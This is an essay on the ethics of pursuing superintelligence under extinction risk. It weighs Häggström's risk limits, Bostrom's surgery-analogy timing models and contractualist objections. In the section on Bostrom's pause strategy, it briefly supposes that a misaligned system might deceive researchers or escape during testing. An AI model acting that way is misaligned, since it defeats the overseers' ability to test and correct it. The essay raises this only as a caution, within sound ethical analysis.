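Suppose the evidence supported a 10% chance of disaster, but disaster was in fact impossible for a reason nobody could have known. The developer is then like Beth, who reasonably believed she had loaded a bullet when she had loaded a blank. If Beth wronged the man on the bench, then the developer wronged the public in the same way.

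Suppose that the evidence never supported the figure and the developer was gullible. The developer is then more like someone who sticks pins in a doll, believing that this may kill a neighbour. The neighbour was never at risk, even on a sensible reading of the evidence, so it is hard to say that anyone infringed the neighbour's right not to be put at risk. The person with the pins was still willing to kill, which is a serious fault and a good reason not to trust them with anything dangerous. Newport's criticism still holds, but it applies to the people rather than the act.

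Given how many informed people put the risk at 5% or more, developers who believe it is that high look more like Beth than like the person with the doll. They can't defend themselves by pointing to the sceptics, because they think the sceptics are mistaken. Their remaining defence is that the danger would be greater without them, which is an argument about competition rather than the size of the risk.

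### Where to draw the line

Olle Häggström (2025) begins *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* with an imagined taxi ride. You are in the back with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether to try jumping the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would say no.

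Häggström, a mathematician in Sweden, compares the taxi driver's choice with OpenAI's decision whether to release GPT-5, which was still ahead when he wrote. He thinks OpenAI should show more restraint than the driver for three reasons: nobody knows the odds for AI, eight billion lives are at stake instead of four, and the driver asks the passengers first, whereas OpenAI doesn't ask the people it puts at risk. The second reason is debatable, because the benefits grow along with the stakes. Saving five minutes is a trivial gain, whereas an AI that cured common diseases would save lives. The taxi example therefore shows that a 1% risk is too much for a small benefit, but not how much risk a large benefit could justify.

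The acceptable risk can't be zero. Häggström would accept a manoeuvre with a fatal risk of 10⁻³⁰. Even crossing a street is probably more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, given that a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war.

One way to find a line between these extremes is to calculate expected deaths by multiplying the number of people who would die by the probability that it happens. For a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, that is 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000. This is an average over many such gambles, each of which kills either everybody or nobody. At 2% the figure is 160 million, and at 10% it is 800 million. Gowers applies the same calculation to reducing the risk, and finds that lowering the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point saves over eight million lives in expectation.

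Many philosophers distrust this multiplication when the chance is tiny and the loss vast. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God, because even a small chance of infinite happiness is worth more than anything they give up. By similar reasoning, you should hand your wallet to a stranger who threatens to destroy the world by magic, since a big enough threat outweighs any doubt about the magic. Häggström shows that counting future people makes even tiny risks look enormous. If the deaths include the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in future, by Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate, a one-in-a-million risk means ten billion expected deaths. With Bostrom's larger estimates, which include people in other galaxies or in computers, even a risk of 10⁻³⁰ can mean trillions, which would rule out everyday acts like crossing a street. Häggström therefore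 gives the 8,000 deaths serious weight but doesn't treat them as decisive.

The comparison to Pascal's wager is a good reason for caution about arguments that rest on a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, but it is a weak defense for a developer who believes the risk is 10%. People reasonably insure their houses against smaller chances than that.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested in 2023 that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return for the benefits of advanced AI. According to Häggström, Aaronson put his own at 2%, because humanity faces many other threats and the hope that AI will save it from them is worth that much risk. Toby Ord estimates the risk this century at one in six from all threats and one in ten from AI, which leaves roughly 7% from everything else. To justify a 2% risk without lowering humanity's overall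 chance of survival, AI would have to remove nearly a third of that other risk. That is possible but far from obvious, though Aaronson may also be counting other benefits. Bostrom calculates that, on some assumptions, people now alive could gain from a much riskier gamble, with up to a 97% chance of catastrophe.

Häggström doesn't give a figure for the risk he would accept, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He says developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of people who work in US national security, 61% put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the limit they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI.

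Faust bargained with his own soul, and a "Faust parameter" is likewise a personal limit. Aaronson would accept a risk of up to 2% for himself, but that doesn't give anyone permission to impose the same risk on people whose limit is lower.

### How small risks add up

A limit on risk also has to specify whether it applies to each release or to all releases together. Häggström warns that if a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new model from every other company. If each release carries a risk p and the risks are independent, the chance of surviving n releases is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 2% per release, that chance falls below 50% at the 35th release.

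| Risk per release | Chance of surviving 10 | Chance of surviving 35 | Chance of surviving 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 2% | 82% | 49% | 13% |
| 10% | 35% | 2.5% | less than 0.01% |

Aaronson seems to have meant that he would accept a 2% risk for the whole enterprise. Spread evenly over 35 releases, that total would allow each one a risk of only about one in 1,700.

An online essay, *On extinction risk over time and AI*, turns this into an argument for stopping now. It argues that people who accept a risk of extinction once will find equally good reasons to accept the next one, and that taking such risks often enough is bound to end in extinction. On this view, people have to refuse at some point, and if they put it off now, they are likely to put it off again.

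The conclusion doesn't follow if the risks shrink. Successive gambles of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on never add up to more than 2%, however many there are. A commenter on the essay also replied that success in building advanced AI could make the world safe enough that nobody has to draw from the urn again. The releases may not be independent either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models part of the danger as depending on how far a company advances AI's abilities, so splitting one large step into ten small releases would not multiply that part by ten.

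These replies show that the table is not a forecast, but they help only a developer who can explain why the risk will fall or how the series will end. Several companies are now each releasing stronger models, and Hubinger says his own company is not clearly on track to solve the problem whose solution would end the series.

### Limits in aviation, nuclear power and the first atomic test

Engineers in other industries aim for much lower risks. Aviation standards usually limit the chance of a failure that would destroy an airliner to about one in a billion per flight hour. American nuclear regulators have long used a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years is about 1% a year, roughly a hundred times the nuclear benchmark, and extinction would kill far more people than a reactor accident.

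The comparison isn't exact, because aircraft makers can test parts until they break and add up the failure rates, whereas nobody has a failure rate for superintelligence. This doesn't obviously favour developers, though, since regulators don't usually relax a limit just because a manufacturer can't show that it has met it.

Before the Trinity test of July 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, some physicists wondered whether it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought it wouldn't, and three of them looked into it further. They concluded in a report that ignition was very unlikely, but recommended more work because their argument was complex and lacked experimental support. Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, and called for further research, but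 released the model anyway. The physicists' report is dated 1946, so their recommendation may not have reached anyone before the test. Häggström's main point still holds, because the people in charge didn't know that ignition was impossible when they went ahead.

Writers on AI sometimes credit the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, with the rule that work should stop if the chance of ignition was above three in a million. The attribution is weak. It usually goes back to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl S. Buck, based on a conversation with Compton many years after the test. In his 1956 memoir, Compton wrote that the bombs must never be made unless calculation firmly ruled ignition out. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, later rejected the figure, saying that ignition was impossible and not a matter of probability. So probably no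 one applied this rule in 1945. Aaronson's 2% is still more than 6,000 times higher than this hypothetical limit.

### Is extinction worse than the deaths it contains?

Counting expected deaths treats extinction only as a very large number of deaths. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought this missed most of what makes extinction bad. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people would say the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second destroys everything that later generations might have had.

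Kellis and Torres (2025), in *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?*, compare two imaginary worlds, one with 11 billion people and the other with 10 billion. The same catastrophe kills 10 billion people in each, leaving a billion survivors in the first and none in the second. What they call an equivalence view holds that the two catastrophes are equally bad, since extinction is bad only because of the suffering and death it involves. This fits a person-affecting view of ethics, which counts only effects on particular people, because nobody is left to miss humanity once everyone has died. A further-loss view holds that the second catastrophe is much worse because it also prevents all the happiness, art and science that might have followed.

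The two views differ most clearly when everyone freely decides not to have children. An equivalence theorist sees nothing wrong with the resulting extinction, whereas a further-loss theorist may see a tragedy greater than any war. Kellis and Torres lean towards equivalence, though they also think a long future for humanity would be good if people's lives were worth living. The choice of view matters less for a violent extinction caused by AI, because theorists on both sides consider the deaths of eight billion people a terrible wrong and disagree only about how much worse the extinction itself makes it.

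Häggström has some sympathy with the further-loss view but has stopped using it to argue for action on AI. He says arguments about people a million years from now are a detour when AI may kill the reader and everyone they love by 2030. Such arguments also bring back Pascal's problem, because the numbers become so large that almost any probability seems to matter. The Russian roulette objection is stronger without them, since it concerns what developers owe to the people they endanger, and people who will never exist can't have been put at risk. A vast future could even count in a developer's favour, if AI turned out to be the best protection against everything else that might prevent that future.

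## Is building superintelligence more like risky surgery than Russian roulette?

Counting only the people alive today also allows a reply, because they will all die anyway. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the comparison with Russian roulette for this reason. A player can stop and be safe, but humanity cannot, because disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people every day. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

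He compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient can expect to live some months, with a small chance of dying each day. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeded, the patient would live many more years in better health. Whether to operate, and when, depends on how dangerous the operation is, how fast the disease is advancing and whether a better surgeon may become available. Superintelligence might similarly kill everyone, or it might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

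The paper takes a person-affecting view that considers only people who already exist, leaving future generations for later work. The Russian roulette objection is also about existing people, so the paper challenges it directly. The paper also sets aside what Bostrom calls "arcane" questions, such as whether people live in a computer simulation.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence. He supposes that with it, medicine would keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400.

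Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x has to be below about 97%. If people could expect only 60 years after a successful launch, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33%.

The general formula also covers how good life is. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate with it, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

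x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

| Quality of life after launch | Highest risk if people then live 60 years | Highest risk if people then live 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 33.3% | 97.1% |
| Twice as good | 66.7% | 98.6% |
| Ten times as good | 93.3% | 99.7% |

The model shows only that launching at a risk below these limits would raise life expectancy. It leaves out the option of launching later at a lower risk, and preferring a normal life to a 4% chance of living 1,400 years is not an arithmetic mistake. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom agreed that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading.

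### How long to wait

A patient can postpone an operation in the hope that it becomes safer. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction g each year. A risk that starts at p₀ falls to p₀e^(−rt) after t years, where r = −ln(1 − g). If the launch happens at time t, a person's expected remaining years are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

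The part before the plus sign counts the years people live while they wait. The part after it multiplies the chance of living to see the launch, the chance that the launch goes well, and the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the slope of E(t) to zero gives the best launch date:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the answer is zero or negative, launching immediately is best. Roughly, waiting is better as long as another year of research lowers the risk by more percentage points than the percentage of people who would die that year and miss a successful launch.

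If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months, after which the risk is still 18.6%. If it starts at 50% and falls at the same rate, the best wait is 9.4 years, and waiting that long raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. If it starts at 5%, people do best to launch immediately.

An early launch comes out best when safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon finished. The longest waits occur when research proceeds at a moderate speed and the starting risk is high. If research makes no progress, immediate launch comes out best even at a 95% risk, since the only alternative is never to launch.

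### What a delay costs

These results depend heavily on how many people die during the wait. Bostrom's Appendix A sets the death rate at 1 in 40 a year, or 2.5%. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people. The death rate in the model is therefore more than three times as high.

The difference matters a great deal for a five-year delay. At 2.5% a year, about 88% of people survive the five years. Launching now at a 20% risk gives each person an 80% chance of reaching the long life, so waiting is equally good only if

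0.88 × (1 − x) = 0.80,

which makes x about 9%. Five years of research would have to cut the risk by more than half. At 0.76% a year, about 96% of people survive the delay, and cutting the risk to about 17% is enough. (Counting the few years that people live while waiting makes the delay look slightly better in both cases.)

Bostrom's 2.5% is the constant annual death rate that gives people 40 more years on average. Most people alive today are young enough that their deaths are decades away, but a constant 2.5% rate moves many of those deaths into the next few years. With today's death rate of 0.76% in the same formula, a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting about 11 years, until the risk is about 6%, instead of eight months. The true rate would rise as today's population grows older, but even at 1% a year the best wait is more than eight years.

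For delays of a few years, then, the model overstates the harm about threefold. This seems to be the most serious problem with the calculations, and it doesn't depend on disagreeing with Bostrom about ethics. The harm is still terrible, because a successful launch might have saved some of the 62 million people who die each year. But one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. A year's delay that lowered the risk by one point would therefore roughly offset the deaths it caused, even if superintelligence could have prevented every death that year.

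### Discounting, better lives and caution

Later versions of the model allow for the possibility that people may value a year of life in the distant future less than next year. Bostrom mostly uses a discount rate of 3%, so each year counts about 3% less than the one before. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, this lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years then count for almost nothing.

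He then supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, which favours launching sooner. This effect is limited, because a better future is also a stronger reason to make sure of reaching it. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, no improvement in life, however great, justifies an immediate launch at a risk above about 34%. Discounting usually favours delay, but it favours launching sooner if life after the launch would be much better.

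The last adjustment is for caution. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom represents this caution with a standard formula in which x years of life are worth x^(1−γ)/(1−γ). A higher γ means more caution, and he takes a middle value of 0.26 from health economics.

The table gives the best waiting times when research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. Each row adds one assumption to those in the row above.

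| Assumptions | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Caution (γ = 0.26) | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

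Even in the most cautious row, a risk that starts at 50% or 80% is still about 21% at launch, which is higher than the one-in-six risk of Russian roulette. That row also assumes only mild caution. Leaving discounting aside, a person with γ = 0.26 and 40 years left would accept a coin toss between immediate death and 103 more years of life, a bet many people would surely refuse.

The lower death rate makes less difference in these fuller models, because the best launch time now depends in large part on the discount rate. With a 3% discount rate, life twice as good and a starting risk of 20%, using the lower death rate changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting a little over two years.

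The economist Charles Jones studied a similar trade-off between extinction risk and wealth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Suppose that incomes grow by 10% a year, the risk is 1% a year, and people initially value a year of life at six times what they spend in a year. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the 10% gain in income outweighs the 1% risk of extinction, which is true until the value of a year of life rises to ten times a year's spending.

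If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. Incomes rise about 55-fold, and the chance of extinction over that time is about one in three. If extra income loses its value faster (γ = 2 in the formula above), the planner stops after about four and a half years, with a risk of about 4%. Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk rises greatly if AI also makes people live longer, because another healthy decade still adds a lot to a rich person's life when more wealth adds little. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on longer lives than on greater wealth.

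### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The timing model assumes that safety research advances at a steady pace, but Bostrom expects it to speed up once developers have a system they could launch. Until then, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess how the final one will behave. Afterwards, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the research. Bostrom calls this speedup a "safety windfall".

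In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after such a system exists, and at 25% a year for the next year. Together these phases cut the risk nearly in half. The rate then drops to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% after that. The best plan is often to pause for some months or a few years to get the fast early reductions in risk, then launch.

If a planner could also speed up the work leading to the system, doing so would often be best. Suppose the system is five years away and the risk starts at 50%, falling by 5% a year until the system exists. After accounting for discounting, better lives and caution, the best plan is to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years ahead of schedule at a risk of about 26%. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that development moves quickly towards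 the capability and then slows down before full use.

This advice depends on the windfall, so it assumes that a system capable of killing everyone is safe to keep and study before launch, and that its help with safety research is honest. A misaligned system might deceive the researchers or escape during the pause. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch, but thinks the main trade-offs would still apply to a gradual process. That is plausible for the harm from waiting but less plausible for the windfall, because a gradual launch would expose people to some of the danger before researchers had finished their tests.

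He also models the tests. In this version, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, so it usually passes. Such tests are better at catching terrible systems than at telling a 10% risk from a 20% risk. In one scenario they lower the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%, but in another they raise it from 15.4% to 16.9% because good results lead to a launch about two years sooner. The best plan is then to follow a rule for responding to evidence instead of fixing a launch date, and it works only if the people in charge are willing to stop when a test fails.

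The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate while people wait. If medicine cut that rate to 1 in 1,400 before launch, people would have less to lose by waiting. In one scenario that starts with a 50% risk, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to almost 15 with a lower discount rate. If wars or new weapons doubled the death rate, the best pause would get shorter in most scenarios.

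Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. A pause that came too early might make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Computer hardware might keep improving, so that AI advanced dangerously fast once the pause ended. Enforcement might require a very powerful state, or a temporary halt might become permanent. A reader on LessWrong replied that several of these describe failed pauses, which are not a reason to oppose one that works. That is a fair point, but a government choosing a policy has to consider how likely that policy is to fail.

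Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive compared with the other pauses he discusses. It needs no new authority, and it ends when a rival catches up. But he says the present lead is a few months, so a developer acting alone could not pause for more than a year without losing it. Following the paper's advice therefore seems to require cooperation between developers or governments, at least when the risk is high. Bostrom writes in the conclusion that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

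### Who gains from an early launch

The surgery analogy fits a healthy 25-year-old poorly, because the heart patient in it has only months to live. In the simple timing model, if the risk from launching starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a person with a 6% yearly chance of dying (roughly an 80-year-old) does best with an immediate launch. A young adult whose chance is 0.1% would gain by waiting well over a decade. Bostrom recognises this conflict and expects an earlier launch to benefit people who are old, sick, poor or miserable.

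Many ethical theories give extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off, a position called prioritarianism. Bostrom thinks this strengthens the case for speed, because the worst off have less to lose and less time to wait. An exception is the view that people have had their full share of life after about 70 years. On that view, an early launch mainly endangers the young, who have not yet had their share, so it would be best to wait much longer.

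Bostrom rejects the full-cup view, suspecting that people find it plausible only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so.

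He does consider concern for others. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but young people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. That isn't obvious, since many parents would die to save a child, and few would want their child to take a serious risk of dying to extend the parents' old age.

The argument about the worst off also assumes that the new medicine reaches them. One LessWrong commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got the 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and the simple model would justify a risk of only about 1 in 78,000. Almost everyone would be taking that risk without getting any benefit. Access would presumably be wider than that but not universal, and the surgery comparison works only for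 people who can expect to receive the cure.

### Future people and the 1,400 years

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper ignores everyone who might live later. He finds this surprising because Bostrom's earlier work on the far future helped persuade many people that preventing extinction matters enormously. He also thinks that leaving future people out lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere results of a calculation.

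Bostrom replied to similar complaints on LessWrong that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may deserve some weight within a more complicated view, like one party in a parliament. The view has some appeal because, as *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* explains, nobody who exists is worse off if people decide not to create someone who would have had a good life.

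But even a modest concern for later generations changes the result. One commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months and expect to live about 1,008 years instead of 1,120. In every case the commenter examined, this trade delayed the launch by at least four years. People who think they owe something to future generations therefore have a strong reason to wait, but that reason does not apply to someone who cares only about people alive today.

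Other readers objected that the 1,400-year figure looks arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily" to show that life expectancy can rise despite a large risk. He added that even if people could live a billion years, the fuller models don't lead to immediate launch in all but extreme cases. He seems right, because with a 3% discount rate, replacing 1,400 years with eternal life raises the now-or-never limit only from 44% to 45%.

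A more important assumption is that superintelligence is the only way to get such long lives. If ordinary biology or narrower AI could slow ageing within 30 years, many people alive today could live longer without the gamble. Bostrom models a sudden fall in the death rate but, as a commenter pointed out, never estimates how likely one is. He replies that longevity research has progressed slowly, but agrees that advances in it would be a reason to wait. He is less hopeful about freezing people for later revival, because almost nobody has taken it up.

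The models also treat death as the worst outcome. Some commenters feared that a few people might control superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If that is a real possibility, the average quality of life after a "successful" launch could be lower than it is now, and the calculation would favour more delay.

### What the patient wants

Bostrom calculates what would be good for people, which may differ from what they want. Häggström is 58, so he might be expected to favour haste more than most, but he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Neither he nor Bostrom has a survey to settle the question. A defender of the calculations could say that people are confused about their own interests. Häggström calls this paternalism, and he doesn't want paternalism that offers people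 long lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

Commenters on LessWrong added that people want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that most people already use devices they don't understand, so AI might help them understand the world better. He said that the wish for the world not to end belonged in an analysis of how to minimise extinction risk, which he had set aside. Setting that wish aside seems too quick, because a woman who wants humanity to outlive her is an existing person whose preference a failed launch would frustrate. Even a person-affecting view therefore has some reason to count it.

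Bostrom's paper notes that the risk x can also stand for the expected share of people who die. A commenter pointed out that the simple model then treats a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as certainly killing 97% of people so that the rest can live 1,400 years, a plan almost anyone would call monstrous. Bostrom answered that killing a random group may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that it would leave some people far worse off than others. A calculation of life expectancy leaves out both considerations. Equal prospects may matter morally, but the distinction between killing people and allowing technology to progress is less helpful to a developer, who actively builds the system.

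Häggström's most important complaint is that Bostrom says "not a word about consent". He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree, but not everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. Bostrom replied to a similar criticism on LessWrong. He said that in the surgery example the patient presumably makes the final decision, and an analysis of the risks can help the patient decide. With AI, he thinks one can study the consequences without settling who ought to choose, and he expects the actual decision to come from a less than fully legitimate process.

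This is a reasonable defence of writing the paper, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to act on it. Surgeons may not operate on competent adults who haven't agreed, even if the operation would probably double their life expectancy. If the surgery comparison is right, building superintelligence might be a good bet for many of the people it endangers, especially the old and the sick. But it would impose the risk on all eight billion people at once, including healthy people who would rather wait.

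## Could the gamble be justified to each person it endangers?

A developer can't ask eight billion people for consent, as a surgeon can ask a patient, but can consider whether each of them would have good reason to object. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon built a moral theory on this idea in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Under his theory, contractualism, people may do only what they could justify to everyone affected. An act is wrong if any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains.

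To reject a rule reasonably, objectors have to compare their own burden with the burdens that other rules would put on other people, and give way if every alternative would leave someone else much worse off. They make this comparison one person at a time. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of killing one man, Bob, to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Utilitarians add up everyone's well-being, so enough small discomforts could outweigh Bob's life. Contractualists compare Bob's death with the discomfort of any one other person, so his burden is greater however many people would be spared.

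Judging the gamble by total well-being can lead to strange conclusions, because the total may include the happiness of AIs. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might accept a risk of human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs. Its evidence about those people is thin, consisting mostly of their ties to the effective altruism movement and one researcher's guess that 10% of AI professionals would accept replacement by morally superior AIs. But if AIs can be happy enough, adding up well-being does justify the risk. Contractualists can resist that conclusion because a being that nobody creates has no complaint.

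Sceptics about adding up harms and benefits across people also lose the familiar argument against extinction that appeals to future generations. If humanity dies out, there will be no future people to object, and Curran (2022) argues in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* that such scepticism conflicts with giving priority to the far future. The objection therefore has to come from people alive now.

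### Judging a risk before or after the outcome

When many people drive, somebody will almost certainly be killed, and that person loses more than anyone would lose by taking a tram instead. Contractualists need to explain why driving is still permissible. Their answer depends on whether they judge a gamble ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, or ex post, by how people fare once the outcome is known.

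Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

- The paralysing vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- The chancy vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others.
- The selective vaccine fully protects 999,000 children and does nothing for 1,000 whose names the doctors already know.

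On the ex post view, the chancy vaccine is wrong because some child will almost certainly die, and a death is a heavier burden than a paralysed leg. The chance that all one million children survive is 0.999 to the power of one million, which is practically zero.

Frick disagrees, and asks what the doctors would choose if they were treating only one child and cared only about her. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, calls her Ann and scores a life in full health at 10, a life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. The chancy vaccine gives Ann an expected score of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, well above the 8 for a paralysed leg, so it is better for her. The same is true of every other child, so the doctors can honestly tell each family, including the bereaved, that they did what was best for that child. They couldn't say this to the 1,000 named children, which is why Frick rejects the selective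 vaccine.

Rüger finds this argument "very seductive" but thinks it adds up different people's interests without appearing to. In his counterexample, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, slightly disfiguring the people inside with splinters. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should save her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1-in-26 chance of being in it. Everyone's expected welfare is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at that box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on Frick's view you should let the hidden person die.

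It is hard to see why covering the glass should make this permissible. The answer also depends on the number of hostages, since with 20 instead of 26, the same calculation would save the person in the ordinary box. Barbara Fried argued in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (2011) that contractualists who take ordinary risks seriously must either forbid all action or let the number of people affected count. Suikkanen has proposed a compromise that weighs both the harms people suffer and the risks they face.

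### When everyone lives or dies together

In all these examples, some people lose while others gain. In an extinction gamble, everyone gets the same result. The table compares 100 people who each face a separate 1% risk of death with 100 people who share a single 1% risk.

| | Separate risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of dying | 1% | 1% |
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that nobody dies | 37% | 99% |
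| Chance that at least one person dies | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that everyone dies | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

Separate and shared risks of the same size are equivalent ex ante but differ greatly ex post, especially in a large population. If eight billion people each faced a separate 1% risk of death, about 80 million would die, and each victim's complaint would count in full. If they all shared a single 1% risk, the chance that anyone dies would stay at 1%. Endörfer thinks contractualists should count a death in full only if someone is almost certain to die, and may discount it otherwise.

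The ex post view is usually the stricter one, but here it is oddly lenient. It could forbid an airline whose falling debris will kill one farmer, yet heavily discount a 1% risk to the whole species. This seems to be more a weakness in the ex post view than a defence of AI developers. The difference does have some basis, because the farmer dies so that other people can fly, whereas extinction leaves nobody to benefit. With no survivors to compare the victims with, both views depend mostly on whether the gamble was a good one for each person.

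That appears to help developers, since Frick's argument about Ann could then be repeated for every person on Earth. But if the chancy vaccine fails Ann, her parents and friends live on, whereas a shared catastrophe would kill them too. Contractualists allow people to have reasons beyond their own well-being, so Ann can object more strongly to a 1% chance of dying along with everyone she loves than to a 1% chance of dying while they survive.

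Developers who discount complaints by the chance of harm also need to explain which kind of chance they mean. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues for discounting by objective chance, not by the decision-maker's ignorance. On this view, if a training method is already bound to produce a lethal system, everyone may have a full complaint against its use, not a tenth of one, even if the developer sincerely put the chance at 10%.

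### Who could reasonably object?

Suppose a successful launch of superintelligence would add 50 years to the life of anyone who received the new medicine (Bostrom's figure is far higher). The table shows how many more years different people could expect to live if nobody launched, if a developer launched now at a 10% risk of extinction, or if the launch came ten years later at a 3% risk. The only deaths it includes during the wait are those from the patient's illness.

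| | No launch | Launch now, 10% risk | Launch in ten years, 3% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy child with 70 years left | 70 | 108 | 117 |
| Dying patient with one year left | 1 | 46 | 1 |
| Adult with 40 years left who doesn't want the medicine or can't get it | 40 | 36 | 39 |

Launching now is much better for the child than never launching, but waiting is better still. Endörfer quotes the philosopher Yunmeng Cai, who holds that people can reasonably reject a risk if a lower one would bring a similar benefit. A developer therefore can't justify the gamble to the child just by showing that it is better for her than having no superintelligence. On these figures, she gains from waiting even if the risk stays at 10%, because she lives ten of her years before facing it, which brings her expected total to 109 years.

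This is the strongest contractualist argument against rushing. It holds even for optimists about AI, because the better the child's future would be after a successful launch, the more she loses if a hasty one fails. But the argument assumes that the slower path exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes developers who fear catastrophe as stuck in a collective action problem, so one company may be unable to offer the child the option in the last column of the table. Her complaint would then be partly against the governments that could.

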